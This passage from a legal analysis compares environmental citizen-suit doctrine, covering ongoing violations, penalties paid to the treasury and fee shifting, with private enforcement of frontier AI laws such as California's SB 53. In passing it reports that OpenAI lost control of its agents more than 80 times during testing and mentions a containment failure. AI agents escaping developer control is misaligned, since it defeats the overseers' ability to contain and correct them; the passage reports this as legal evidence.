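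Miller also doubted that notice exists only to let violators avoid being sued. A company that has to build a treatment plant can't comply in sixty days either, but notice still gives it time to negotiate or show that the plaintiff is mistaken. And a citizen suit interferes with the government's bargains just as much while the pollution continues as after it stops.

Miller is probably right that Congress never considered whether citizens could sue over violations that have ended, though Marshall's reading is closer to ordinary English. Either way, state legislators who copied section 505 into an AI law would adopt a phrase that Congress took from a statute with different remedies.

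### Alleging a violation in good faith

The majority allowed plaintiffs to sue if they allege a continuing violation in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry. They have to prove it later if the defendant disputes it. The Department of Justice had argued for this standard because monitoring reports usually become public weeks after the month they cover, so nobody outside a plant can know whether it is exceeding its limits on the day a suit is filed.

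The government had its own reasons for seeking a compromise. Powers, who took part in the discussions, recalls that some Justice Department officials favored the company's position. Others feared it would limit the EPA too, because some of the agency's enforcement powers also depend on a finding that someone "is in violation."

Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Stevens and O'Connor, agreed that the case should go back to the lower court but objected to basing a court's power on an allegation. He would have asked whether the company was actually in violation on the day of the suit. This test was still generous to plaintiffs, because he thought a company stayed in violation until it had taken steps that clearly cured the problem. He also argued that if the violation was over, the plaintiffs had no injury that a court could remedy, an argument he took further in *Steel Co.* (1998). In memos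 that Powers found among Marshall's papers, Marshall called their disagreement about jurisdiction a "semantic squabble," and Scalia conceded that it was unlikely to change the result of any Clean Water Act case.

The good-faith standard would help AI watchdogs less than it helped the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, which had years of the company's own figures as evidence. Someone who suspects that a developer is still skipping a monthly security review would often have no evidence of it, and a court could dismiss a complaint based on suspicion alone.

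### What was left of the penalty

The Fourth Circuit's *Chesapeake Bay Found., Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1988) set out two ways to prove an ongoing violation:

- Show that violations continued on or after the day of the complaint.
- Show a continuing likelihood that intermittent or sporadic violations would recur.

Under the second test, a violation stays ongoing until "there is no real likelihood of repetition." In *Chesapeake Bay Found. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield* (1988), the trial judge, Robert Merhige, decided that the groups had met this test. The company had finished improving its treatment system in October 1983 but still exceeded its nitrogen limit that winter. At the trial in December 1984, the plaintiffs' expert expected the plant to exceed the limit again, and one of the company's own witnesses admitted some doubt. The improvements turned out to work, but nobody could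 have been confident of that in June 1984, so Merhige reinstated the full penalty.

The company appealed again. In the Fourth Circuit's *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1989), the judges agreed that the likelihood of more violations must be judged as of the day of the suit, without hindsight. But they struck down the chlorine penalties. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Chesapeake Bay Found. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1989), plaintiffs must show an ongoing violation of each permit limit, and the chlorine violations had ended for good before the suit. That left the $289,822 penalty for nitrogen, less than a quarter of the original sum.

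Other courts have been less strict. Powers describes a 1993 case against Texaco in which the Third Circuit let an ongoing violation of one limit support claims about others if the same technical problem had caused them all. This approach would be better for AI. If a developer rushed a release and skipped both a cybersecurity test and a biological-weapons test, later completing one shouldn't end the claim over that test when the developer might rush again.

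Miller predicted that *Gwaltney* would give companies an incentive to drag out a case until they had complied. The 1989 ruling removed much of that incentive, since the company still owed the nitrogen penalty despite its nearly perfect record after the suit. The company also still had good reason to comply before the suit. Citizen suits continued, and Powers cites a 1995 study that found almost five times as many environmental prosecutions by citizens as by the federal government.

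The government itself can sue over violations that have ended. It sued the Smithfield companies over their wastewater in 1996, and Ervin's *United States of America v. Smithfield Foods Incorporated* describes an appeal against the resulting $12.6 million penalty. The trial court had rejected Smithfield's *Gwaltney* defense. SB 53 would probably work the same way, because its penalty clause applies to a developer that fails to do what the law requires and doesn't require the failure to be continuing when the attorney general sues.

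### Repeated violations and old waste

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to let citizens seek penalties and sue over past violations if there is evidence that they were repeated, as well as over continuing ones. If a refinery exceeds an emissions limit in March and again in June, then repairs its equipment in July, its neighbors can still sue in September. If it exceeded the limit only in March, they can sue only if more violations are likely.

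Congress never made the same change to the Clean Water Act, so citizens may be able to sue a factory that has fixed all its equipment over last year's smoke but not over last year's wastewater. The 1990 wording also doesn't specify how far apart two violations can be, or how similar they must be, to count as a repetition.

By contrast, a 1984 amendment to RCRA, the federal waste statute, lets private parties sue anyone who has contributed to the past or present handling of waste that may now present an imminent and substantial danger. A company that buried drums of solvent in 1975 can face a suit today if the drums are leaking, even if burying them was legal at the time. In *Gwaltney*, Marshall cited the amendment as evidence that Congress knew how to allow suits over past conduct when it wanted to.

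But the danger has to exist when the plaintiff sues. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company cleaned oil-contaminated soil from its property and later sued the previous owners for the cost. The Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not allow the suit because the danger was gone by then.

### Violations that have not started yet

A federal appeals court recently considered the opposite problem, a plaintiff who sues before the violation begins. New Hampshire's legislature voted in June 2025 to end the state's vehicle emissions inspections on January 31, 2026. Gordon-Darby, whose subsidiary ran the inspections, gave notice in October and sued on December 8. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that all parties agreed the state would be violating the Clean Air Act from January 31 unless the EPA approved the change by then. The judge ordered the state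 to continue the inspections.

On April 30, the First Circuit suspended that order in *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. Quinn* (2026). It concluded that the state would probably win its appeal, because neither the Clean Air Act's wording nor *Gwaltney* seemed to allow a suit over a violation that lay entirely in the future. *Gwaltney* concerned a past polluter that might pollute again, whereas New Hampshire had not yet stopped its inspections when the company sued. The ruling is not final, since the judges were deciding only whether to suspend the order during the appeal. But the company responded by announcing that it would file a new suit, according to NHPR's *Company at center of lawsuit over NH vehicle inspections vows to keep fighting* (2026).

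The same wording would cause a serious problem in an AI law. Suppose a developer announces that it will publish a model's weights next month without the biological-weapons test that its framework requires. If the judges' preliminary view is right, a watchdog would have to wait until the release to sue, and by then an injunction could not get the weights back. The First Circuit left open whether a watchdog could send its notice before the violation occurred. If it could not, it would have to wait another sixty days after the release to sue.

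California's Proposition 65 offers a solution by letting courts issue injunctions against anyone who "threatens to violate" the law. It defines threatening to violate as creating a substantial probability that a violation will occur. An announced release date would be good evidence of that probability.

### Which AI violations continue

No court has decided whether any breach of a frontier AI law is continuing or finished, so the classification below is inferred from the pollution cases. The relevant duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are nearly identical, so the classification should be the same in both states, apart from the deadline for reporting incidents.

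A large developer that has never published a framework is in violation every day until it does. This is the clearest continuing violation under either statute and the easiest to prove. It would seldom lead to a judgment, though, because a developer that received a notice could publish something within sixty days.

Suppose a developer discovers and confirms a critical safety incident on March 1 and reports it on April 10. The report was due on March 16 in California and would have been due on March 4 in New York. The violation continues until the developer reports the incident on April 10, and it probably ends before any outsider knows about it. A plaintiff could then sue only by showing that more late reports were likely, perhaps because the developer had missed earlier deadlines and still had nobody in charge of reporting. Since the reports are confidential, a watchdog would rarely have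 evidence of such a pattern.

Whether releasing a model without a promised safeguard is a continuing violation depends on what the developer promised. A developer that promised to monitor a model for misuse breaks that promise every day it offers the model without monitoring. The lack of safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would probably also count as continuing, because OpenAI could have added them at any time.

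If the developer broke a promise of two weeks of outside testing before release, it would argue that the breach was complete on release day and no later test could undo it. The plaintiff would reply that SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others, which the developer is still doing. Wetlands cases support the plaintiff. In *Sasser v. EPA* (1993), the Fourth Circuit treated a landowner who had filled a wetland without a permit as violating the law every day the fill remained. A judge might well treat a model that the developer runs on its own servers the same way, because the developer can withdraw it.

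Open-weight models are harder to classify, since the developer may do nothing more after publishing the weights. In *Hamker*, the Fifth Circuit held that the lingering effects of a pipeline leak were not a continuing violation. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Upstate Forever v. Kinder Morgan* (2018), where gasoline was still seeping through the ground toward streams after the company had repaired its pipeline. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision because of a separate dispute about groundwater. Copies of a model spreading from one user to another resemble the seeping gasoline more than a finished leak. But the developer has no practical way to remove those copies, so a judge might hesitate to call their spread a continuing violation.

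Both statutes forbid *making* a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If a developer's executive makes one in an interview, the violation is over the same day. If the statement stays on the developer's website, a plaintiff could argue that the developer makes it again to every reader. The developer would probably borrow a rule from defamation law, under which an online post generally counts as a single publication for the deadline to sue. The developer probably has the better argument, unless it repeats the statement in a new report. A legislature could settle the matter by adding a duty to correct false statements.

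Neither statute directly forbids a developer from losing control of a model, so the violation in a containment failure would be a breach of whatever the developer's framework promised about security or internal testing. One such failure, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, lasted about two and a half days, so it ended long before any notice period could have run.

A plaintiff would have to rely on the likelihood of another failure. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which would help a great deal. When the Fourth Circuit sent *Gwaltney* back for more findings, it quoted the Supreme Court's point that a company exceeding its limits one month in every three is as much "in violation" as one that exceeds them constantly. But the plaintiff would have to link the failures to the same promise or the same cause, and show that on the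 day of the suit it was still doubtful whether the safeguards OpenAI had since added worked. The public learned the figure from the attorney general's complaint in November, so a watchdog that sued in September would not have had it.

### Ending a violation by rewriting the framework

Gwaltney had to rebuild part of its treatment system to end its violations, but an AI developer could try to end its own by editing a document.

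Suppose a developer promises two weeks of outside testing in its framework but releases a model after one. A watchdog sends its notice on June 1. On June 20 the developer changes the framework to require only one week. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, which means by July 20. With a sixty-day notice period, the watchdog can't sue until July 31. The developer has met the publication requirement eleven days before then, without any further testing of the model.

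This would probably defeat a private plaintiff's suit under the Clean Water Act's wording. On July 31 the developer is complying with its current framework, and it can't easily break the old promise again because that promise no longer exists. Miller raised a similar question about pollution permits. The act covers a permit that "is in effect," so he thought citizens might lose their claims under an old permit once a new one replaced it. But an agency writes the new permit, whereas SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's changes.

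Rewriting the framework wouldn't erase the earlier breach, and the attorney general could still seek a penalty for it. The developer must follow its published framework, so a judge could hold it to the old version until the new one appeared. The developer would also have to explain publicly why one week of testing is enough, shortly after being accused of skipping the second week. If it knew the explanation was false, it might breach the separate ban on misleading statements. But even a weak justification would satisfy the publication rule.

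An AI law with citizen suits should therefore provide that a developer can't end a violation by rewriting the promise it broke. The developer could end it by doing what it had promised, by withdrawing the model, or by persuading the judge that a new safeguard protects the public at least as well as the old one. The last option matters because developers sometimes learn that a test is useless, and nobody benefits if a court makes them run it anyway. However, the rule would give developers one more reason to make their promises vague, because they couldn't easily escape them later by rewriting them.

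### When the worst violation happens only once

The best argument for limiting private suits to continuing violations is that such suits can still change what the developer does. An injunction may get a missing safeguard built. A suit over last year's late report produces only a penalty, and if the developer has already improved its procedures, the public gains little beyond deterrence. The limit also rewards developers for fixing problems quickly and makes them a little less afraid to be candid, since a detailed public account of a failure and its repair would not automatically become evidence for a private suit.

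These arguments are weaker for AI than for pollution. Marshall's test depends on whether a violation will recur, not on how serious it was. That makes some sense for a meatpacking plant, where harm accumulates over many discharges. A frontier developer might cause its worst harm through one decision, such as publishing the weights of a model that can help people make a pathogen. It may never do so again, which would be a defense under *Gwaltney*.

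Supporters of leaving enforcement to the attorney general could answer that the state can already sue over a single breach that has ended, and that anyone injured by the breach can seek damages. That still leaves serious violations that harmed nobody and that the attorney general decided to ignore. For example, a developer might skip a biological-weapons test and discover later that the model was harmless. The developer would still have risked other people's lives, and if nobody can penalize it, it has little reason not to do so again. However, a plaintiff who could show that the developer would probably skip another test might satisfy *Gwaltney*.

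Since SB 53's penalties are small, a private suit over a violation that has ended would deter mainly by exposing the violation. That is a weaker reason to allow private suits than the chance to stop a dangerous release.

RCRA's approach would cover part of the gap. If a past breach has left a danger that still exists, such as stolen weights in circulation, a plaintiff could sue over the danger without having to argue that the breach continues. A judge could order the developer to warn likely targets or help other companies detect the stolen model. But under SB 53's definitions, the developer might not have had to report the theft, so the plaintiff would first have to find out about it some other way.

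### Three possible wordings

A legislature could allow private suits only against a developer that is "in violation," as the Clean Water Act does. It could instead allow them against a developer that "has repeatedly violated" the law, which is roughly the wording Congress added to the Clean Air Act. Or it could allow suits over any violation within a fixed period, such as the past two years. The table applies each wording separately to the situation on the day of the suit.

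| Breach | "In violation" | "Has repeatedly violated" | Any violation in the past two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework still unpublished | Yes | Unclear, because one long omission may not count as repeated | Yes |
| Incident report filed 25 days late | Only if more late reports are likely | Only if it was late before | Yes |
| Hosted model still lacking a promised safeguard | Probably | Unclear, for the same reason as the framework | Yes |
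| False statement posted once and never corrected | Disputed, probably not | No | Yes |
| Containment failure that ended in three days | Only if another is likely | Only if it has happened before | Yes |

The second wording would work badly on its own because it may not cover a developer whose single violation continues. Congress avoided this problem in the Clean Air Act by adding the new words and keeping the old ones. Together, the two wordings work well for late reports and repeated containment failures, and a plaintiff would not have to predict what the developer will do next. They still exclude a single grave violation that has ended.

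The fixed period is the simplest to apply. Lawyers would no longer argue about whether a statement left on a web page counts as a new statement each day, and a developer couldn't avoid a suit by rewriting its framework. But it would allow a suit over a transparency report published two days late eighteen months earlier. Because there are so few large developers to sue, watchdogs might well bring such cases.

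The date when the period for suing starts matters as much as its length. California generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state. If a developer broke its framework in January 2028, an audit of the kind Illinois will require might not reveal the breach until early 2029, after a one-year deadline had passed. The period should start when the violation becomes public, with an outer limit of perhaps five years so that developers don't have to defend decisions that people may no longer remember.

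No one appears to have published a view on which wording an AI law should use. Anyone copying the environmental rules could defend either of the first two, since Congress has used both. The best choice is probably a combination that lets private parties sue over continuing, threatened and repeated violations of any duty, but over a single finished violation only if it involved a safeguard or test that the developer had promised for a catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general could then sue over a two-day delay, but private parties could still sue the developer that skipped its biological-weapons test once.

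## Penalties paid to the treasury

Once a developer has fixed its violation, a penalty may be the only remedy a court can still order. In an environmental citizen suit, the violator pays the whole penalty to the US Treasury, not to the plaintiff.

When Congress has wanted private parties to look for violations, it has let them keep part of the money recovered. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Plaintiffs under the Clean Water Act get no share of the penalties. Their suits remain public enforcement because they are collecting a debt that the violator owes to the public.

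### How a judge sets the amount

The Clean Water Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 "per day for each violation." Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to $68,445 (EPA, *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, 2025). In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 consumer price index, which is used to calculate the annual increase.

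Within that maximum, the judge must consider:

- how serious the violation was
- how much money the violator gained from it
- whether the violator has a history of such violations
- whether it tried in good faith to comply
- what the penalty would do to its finances
- "such other matters as justice may require"

Congress did not say how much weight each factor should get. Some judges start from the maximum and work down, while others start from the violator's savings and adjust. The Environmental Law Reporter (1991) describes a pollution case brought by the government in which the judge gave the company credit for improving its existing plant and for the lack of proven environmental damage, but still set the penalty above the company's estimated savings.

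The savings matter because a company still comes out ahead if it pays a penalty smaller than what it saved by breaking the law. In *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court case about the incinerator company that arranged for South Carolina to sue it, the company violated its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995 and saved $1,092,581. Its penalty was $405,800, or about $830 per mercury violation. The trial judge thought this was enough because the company also faced large legal bills, its own and the plaintiffs'.

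### Steel Co. and the late forms

In 1995, Citizens for a Better Environment found that a small Chicago steel company had not filed its annual hazardous-chemical forms under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act since 1988. The group gave notice that it would sue. The company's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the company had filed all fifteen missing forms during the notice period, and that the group had sued anyway.

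In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that Citizens for a Better Environment lacked standing to sue a company over what the Environmental Law Reporter's *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Env't* (1998) calls "purely past violations." The group already had the information it wanted when it sued, and it did not claim that the company was about to break the law again. A penalty paid to the Treasury would have done no more for the group than for any other taxpayer.

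### Laidlaw and deterrence

The result was different two years later because Laidlaw was still exceeding its mercury limit when the environmental groups sued. The company argued that it had injured nobody, since the trial judge had found no proof that its mercury harmed the river. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the plaintiffs had to show an injury to themselves, not to the environment. Kenneth Lee Curtis, a member of Friends of the Earth who lived half a mile from the incinerator, said he wanted to fish and swim in the river as he had when he was a teenager, but stayed away because he worried about the discharges. The majority found this a reasonable reaction to continuous illegal pollution. Justice Scalia pointed out in his dissent that Curtis had also testified that pollution was not why he stopped going to the river.

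Laidlaw also argued, as the steel company had, that a penalty paid to the government could not help the plaintiffs. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, answered that a penalty can help them by stopping an ongoing violation and deterring future ones. She wrote that a defendant "once hit in its pocketbook will surely think twice before polluting again."

Scalia replied that only the fear of future penalties deters polluters. Laidlaw already had reason for that fear, because South Carolina had just penalized it, and he doubted that a federal penalty for past discharges would add much. The majority answered that a threat works only if people believe someone will carry it out. It also noted that the state's $100,000 penalty had been too small to take away what the company had saved by violating its permit.

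A federal plaintiff's right to seek a penalty depends heavily on whether the defendant is violating the law when the suit is filed. If the defendant complies later, the claim survives unless it is "absolutely clear" that the violation will not recur. Laidlaw said it had since closed and dismantled the incinerator, and the Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether that met the standard.

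Under a federal AI law, a developer that published a missing transparency report during the notice period would be in the steel company's position. A developer that was still offering a model without a promised safeguard would be in Laidlaw's. State courts have their own standing rules, so a citizen suit under SB 53 in a California court would not automatically fail because of *Steel Co.*

The *Laidlaw* majority accepted that the deterrent effect of some penalties might be "so insubstantial or so remote" that a plaintiff would lack standing to seek them. Private plaintiffs might therefore lack standing to seek penalties under a federal AI law that copied SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, so its lawyers could argue that the penalty would not deter it.

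### When the money goes somewhere else

Under the Clean Air Act, penalties from citizen suits go into a special Treasury fund that Congress can use to pay for the EPA's air enforcement. After asking for the EPA's view, a judge can instead order the violator to spend up to $100,000 of the penalty on a project that benefits public health or the environment, such as cleaner school buses in a refinery's neighborhood. Congress set that limit in 1990, and the maximum penalty for a single day's violation is now higher.

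The Clean Water Act has no such exception. In *Public Interest Research Group v. Powell Duffryn Terminals* (1990), the Third Circuit ruled that a judge could not put a penalty into a fund for New Jersey's environment.

Settlement money does not always have to go to the treasury. In *Sierra Club v. Electronic Controls Design* (1990), the Ninth Circuit approved, over the federal government's objection, a settlement in which a company paid environmental organizations. The court reasoned that the payments were not penalties because no judge had found a violation. Scalia objected to such arrangements in his *Laidlaw* dissent, writing that the threat of huge penalties gives plaintiffs "massive bargaining power," which they often use to make defendants pay for environmental projects that the plaintiffs choose.

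Federal policy on these projects has changed with the administration. In 2017 the Justice Department restricted settlements that pay outside groups. It had lifted the restriction by 2022, but Attorney General Pam Bondi reinstated it in February 2025, with exceptions that include payments to remedy the harm at issue. Her policy covers settlements the department itself signs, so a private plaintiff and a company can still agree on a project, although the department can object during its 45-day review.

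### A sixty-day breach in numbers

Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to monitor a model for use in planning cyberattacks, then offers the model for sixty days without that monitoring. The table compares the most the developer could owe under different rules and gives each sum as a share of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large.

| Rule | Calculation | Maximum | Share of $500 million |
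|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, counted as one violation | 1 × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Clean Water Act's daily maximum | 60 × $68,445 | $4,106,700 | 0.8% |
| Top tier of SB 53's July 2025 draft | 1 × $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | 2% |
| SB 53, if each day were a violation | 60 × $1,000,000 | $60,000,000 | 12% |

The daily penalty passes $1 million on the fifteenth day. If SB 53 treats the whole breach as one violation, a developer that has already reached the maximum owes nothing extra for leaving the monitoring off for another year. A daily penalty keeps growing, so the developer always has a reason to fix the problem sooner.

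Even the Clean Water Act's rate may be too low for AI. Suppose that releasing the model early, before the monitoring was ready, earned the developer an extra $200,000 a day, or $12 million over the sixty days. That is almost three times the maximum under the daily rate. The developer might also never get caught. For the breach to be unprofitable on average, the penalty has to satisfy

penalty ≥ gain ÷ chance of having to pay it.

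If the developer has a one-in-four chance of paying, the penalty would have to be $48 million. This calculation leaves out bad publicity and legal costs, which might worry a developer more than the fine. But a judge applying the Clean Water Act's factors would at least have to consider the $12 million, whereas SB 53 ties the penalty amount only to the severity of the violation.

### Why California cut the maximum from $10 million

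California's legislators had earlier considered much larger penalties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, tied penalties to training costs for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. For a first offense, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later offenses it was 30 percent. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first offense would have been at least about $10 million, and it would have risen as models became more expensive.

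Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million as one of the changes they made "to address opposition concerns." The committee gives no separate reason for the cut and does not explain how legislators chose the new figure.

The opponents still objected. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error." They wanted the state to focus on material failures and give businesses at least sixty days to fix a violation. Environmental citizen suits usually require sixty days' notice, but the groups' proposal would have restricted the attorney general too.

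Their complaint about paperwork arose partly from the amendments. Legislators had removed both the July draft's $10,000 maximum for unknowing errors that endangered nobody and its $10 million maximum, so the same $1 million limit now covers a missing document and a skipped biological-weapons test. The attorney general and the courts have to judge the difference in severity.

### What counts as one violation

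Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about how to count violations. Before 1987, the Clean Water Act's maximum penalty was $10,000 a day. In a case against the chemical company Hercules for 168 pre-1987 violations, a court applied that maximum once per day, however many violations occurred that day (Environmental Law Reporter, 1989). The 1987 amendment raised the maximum and applied it "for each violation," so a factory that breaks three limits on the same day can now owe three penalties.

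Violations of monthly averages are harder to count. If a plant exceeds its average limit for June, that could be one violation or thirty. In *Gwaltney*, the trial judge counted every day of the month, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 1986. But another court decided that exceeding a *daily* average was a violation only on the day of the measurement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1988). An appeals court also let a plaintiff count one excessive discharge against both a seven-day limit and a thirty-day limit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1990).

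No court has yet had to count violations of SB 53. Suppose a developer releases a model without three promised safeguards and leaves them out for sixty days. A judge could count one violation for the release, three for the broken promises, sixty if each day counts separately, or 180 if each promise counts separately on each day. At up to $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty would range from $1 million to $180 million.

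The lower counts seem more likely, because SB 53 does not mention days. New York's RAISE Act sets a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a statement of ownership, which suggests its legislators would have made the larger penalties daily too if they had intended that. But California prosecutors have won large sums by counting many small violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per communication. That case was based partly on the unfair-competition law, which the attorney general is now using against OpenAI.

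A legislature could avoid most of this uncertainty by setting a daily penalty for breaching any duty that the developer could start meeting at any time, such as monitoring a model or publishing a framework. A one-time breach, such as releasing a model's weights without a promised test, would need a larger single penalty, because a daily rate would penalize it very little. The Clean Water Act also treats one "operational upset" that breaks several pollutant limits at once as a single violation. A similar rule would make sense when one containment failure breaks several promises in a framework, though it shouldn't let a developer combine 80 separate failures into one.

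### General Fund, enforcement or safety testing

SB 53's penalty clause does not name a fund, so the money would presumably go to California's General Fund, which pays for most state services. This is the easiest arrangement to defend, because nobody who decides whether to sue benefits directly. It is also fair to taxpayers, because the General Fund pays the attorney general's enforcement costs, according to an Assembly Appropriations Committee estimate reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

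Legislators could instead reserve the penalties for the attorney general's AI work. They have done something similar with unfair-competition penalties, which pay for enforcing consumer-protection laws. A single maximum penalty under SB 53 would cover about half of the $2 million a year that the state's Department of Justice once estimated the bill would cost. The money would be unpredictable, though, and legislators might cut the office's regular budget whenever a large penalty came in. An office that depended on penalties might also favor cases likely to bring in more money over more important ones.

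The third option is to spend penalties on independent safety testing, much as the Clean Air Act lets judges direct them to mitigation projects. SB 53 sets up a group to plan one possible recipient, CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research on safe AI, if legislators fund it. Penalties could buy outside researchers time on the cluster to test models. This would connect the payment to the harm more closely than sending it to the General Fund would, because a developer that skipped a test would pay for others to run tests.

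Spending penalties on testing would require strict rules, because some of the groups most likely to sue might also want to do the testing. A watchdog that could direct a penalty to its own laboratory would be collecting a bounty for suing, which environmental law avoids. A state body should choose the recipients, and the plaintiff and its partners should be ineligible. The same restriction should apply to settlements, or a plaintiff could drop its claim for a penalty in exchange for a donation to a friendly organization. With those rules, testing seems the best use of penalties from private suits, but the General Fund is the better choice if legislators don't trust anyone to distribute the money fairly.

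### Abuse and the reason to sue

Defenders of the Treasury rule say it prevents abuse because nobody can profit from the penalty. California's Proposition 65 provides some support. It lets private plaintiffs keep a quarter of the penalties they win over missing warnings about toxic chemicals, and they send thousands of notices a year. The National Environmental Law Center, which cannot keep any penalties, has averaged about three suits a year. But the comparison is rough, because a notice costs far less than a suit and Proposition 65 covers a vast number of ordinary products.

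Sending penalties to the treasury does not remove every financial motive for suing. In *Steel Co.*, the Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief opposing the environmental group, complaining that activists could "reap windfall attorneys' fees" merely by showing that a company had filed its reports late (WLF, *The Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, 1997). The penalties in that case would have gone to the Treasury, so the foundation was objecting to legal fees, which need their own limits. Scalia's worry about bargaining power would also remain, although SB 53's low maximum penalty would give a plaintiff less to threaten with, at least if judges counted violations conservatively.

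The opposite complaint is that a plaintiff who gets no money has too little reason to sue. Environmental groups have brought many suits without a bounty because they care about the result. AI watchdogs may be similar. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with no prospect of payment. But an AI case could require expensive experts, and few groups are likely to have both the knowledge and the money to bring one. Giving them a share of the penalty would not help much, because a quarter of SB 53's maximum penalty is $250,000, and a contested lawsuit could easily cost that much.

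A bounty might work better for employees, who often know about violations that no outsider could discover. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation but offers no reward. But $250,000 is less than many frontier AI researchers earn in a year, so it would be poor compensation for a ruined career. A legislature that wanted to pay for inside information would first have to raise the maximum penalty.

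## Making the losing defendant pay legal fees

An environmental group that wins a citizen suit gets no damages and no share of the penalty, but it still has legal bills. Under the American rule, which applies in most US lawsuits, each side pays its own legal fees, whoever wins. In *Alyeska Pipeline v. Wilderness Society* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let federal judges make an exception for public-interest cases on their own authority, and left exceptions to Congress.

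Congress has made many exceptions to the rule that each side pays its own legal fees, and nearly every environmental citizen-suit provision contains one. Their wording varies, and it determines who can recover fees.

### "Appropriate" and "prevailing"

The Clean Air Act's citizen-suit section lets a judge award litigation costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees, "to any party, whenever the court determines such award is appropriate" (quoted in *Blue Skies Alliance v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality*). The Clean Water Act had the same wording until 1987, when Congress inserted "prevailing or substantially prevailing" before "party," according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

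The insertion must have seemed minor, because the U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled that "appropriate" requires some success. In *Ruckelshaus v. Sierra Club* (1983), two environmental groups had challenged the EPA's sulfur dioxide limits for coal-burning power plants and lost on every claim. A lower court still awarded them about $45,000 and $46,000 for contributing to the goals of the act. The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. The majority doubted that Congress wanted a company that had refuted every charge to pay its opponents' legal fees as well as its own.

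### Hours times rate

Judges calculate an award by multiplying the hours the lawyers reasonably spent by a reasonable hourly rate, a product called the lodestar. The rate is the market rate, even for a nonprofit group's salaried lawyers. Judges reduce the award if the plaintiff won only part of the case.

A Vermont landowner sued the city of Burlington over a landfill next to his property, and the judge ordered the city to close it. The landowner's legal fees came to $198,027.50 under the lodestar method, which multiplies reasonable hours by a reasonable hourly rate. The judge added 25 percent, or about $49,500, because the lawyers would have earned nothing if they had lost. In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court struck out the bonus by six votes to three.

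Justice Scalia argued for the majority that a bonus for risk would encourage lawyers to bring weak cases. Suppose one claim has an 80 percent chance of winning and another has a 20 percent chance. A lawyer who is paid only for winning prefers the first because it is four times as likely to pay. A bonus that fully compensated for risk would multiply the fee by 1.25 for the strong claim and by 5 for the weak one. Both would then pay the same on average, so the lawyer would have no financial reason to choose the strong claim.

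Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that lawyers also compare these cases with ordinary work. Hourly clients pay even if they lose. If a citizen suit pays the same rate but only after a victory, even a strong suit is worth less to a lawyer than routine hourly work. The arithmetic in both arguments seems right to me, but the arguments compare different things.

 Scalia was comparing strong citizen suits with weak ones, while Blackmun was comparing citizen suits with everything else a lawyer could be doing.

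### When the defendant collects

A defendant that wins a citizen suit usually still pays its own lawyers. Babich (2002) explains in *Fee Shifting After Buckhannon* that courts award fees to defendants only if the suit was frivolous or groundless, if the plaintiff brought it in bad faith, or if the plaintiff kept going after it became clear that the suit was baseless. For example, the steel company that filed its chemical forms late won in the Supreme Court and then asked the environmental group to pay its fees, but the Seventh Circuit refused.

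The imbalance is deliberate. Courts treat citizen plaintiffs as performing a public service, and few groups would sue if losing a reasonable case meant paying a large company's lawyers.

### The end of the catalyst rule

Until 2001, most federal appeals courts applied the catalyst rule, under which a plaintiff could recover fees if its suit caused the defendant to change course without a judgment. In *Buckhannon Board and Care Home, Inc. v. West Virginia Department of Health* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the catalyst rule for statutes that award fees to a "prevailing party." An assisted-living company had challenged a state requirement that residents be able to escape a fire by themselves. The legislature repealed the requirement, the judge dismissed the case, and the company asked for its fees. The justices held, five to four, that a party prevails only by winning court-ordered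 relief, such as a judgment or a consent decree (a settlement that a judge enters as an order).

Scalia, concurring, pointed out that a defendant may give in to a bad claim because the lawsuit is expensive or embarrassing. He thought it worse to award fees to an "extortionist" than to deny them to some deserving plaintiffs.

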